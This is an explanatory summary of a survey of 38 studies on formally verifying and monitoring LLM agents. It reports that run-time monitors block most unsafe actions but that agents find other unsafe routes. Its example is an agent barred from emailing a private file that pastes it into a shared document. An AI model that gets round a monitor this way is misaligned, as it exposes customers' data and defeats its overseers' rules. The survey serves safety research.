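A proof about an agent's plan applies only to that plan, and a language model may produce a different one the next time it gets the same task, because it chooses its output partly at random. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reviews 38 studies of specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour, and reports that no existing system formally guarantees that an agent will complete a whole task safely. Errors in translating requirements into formulas are the main bottleneck, and an inaccurate model of the agent's surroundings can undermine a proof even when the formula is right.

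The survey rates run-time monitoring as the most mature way to enforce safety. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe actions by about 65%. But these methods guarantee only that single steps or short sequences are safe. In another study, monitoring blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that use software tools to carry out transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. For example, an agent that can't email a customer's file might paste its contents into a shared document, which follows the rule about emails but violates the requirement behind it that the file stay private.

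All of these figures could change. The survey rates seven of its nine main findings lowest for certainty, because each depends on only one or two studies in narrow settings. The result about transactions comes from a single unreplicated study.
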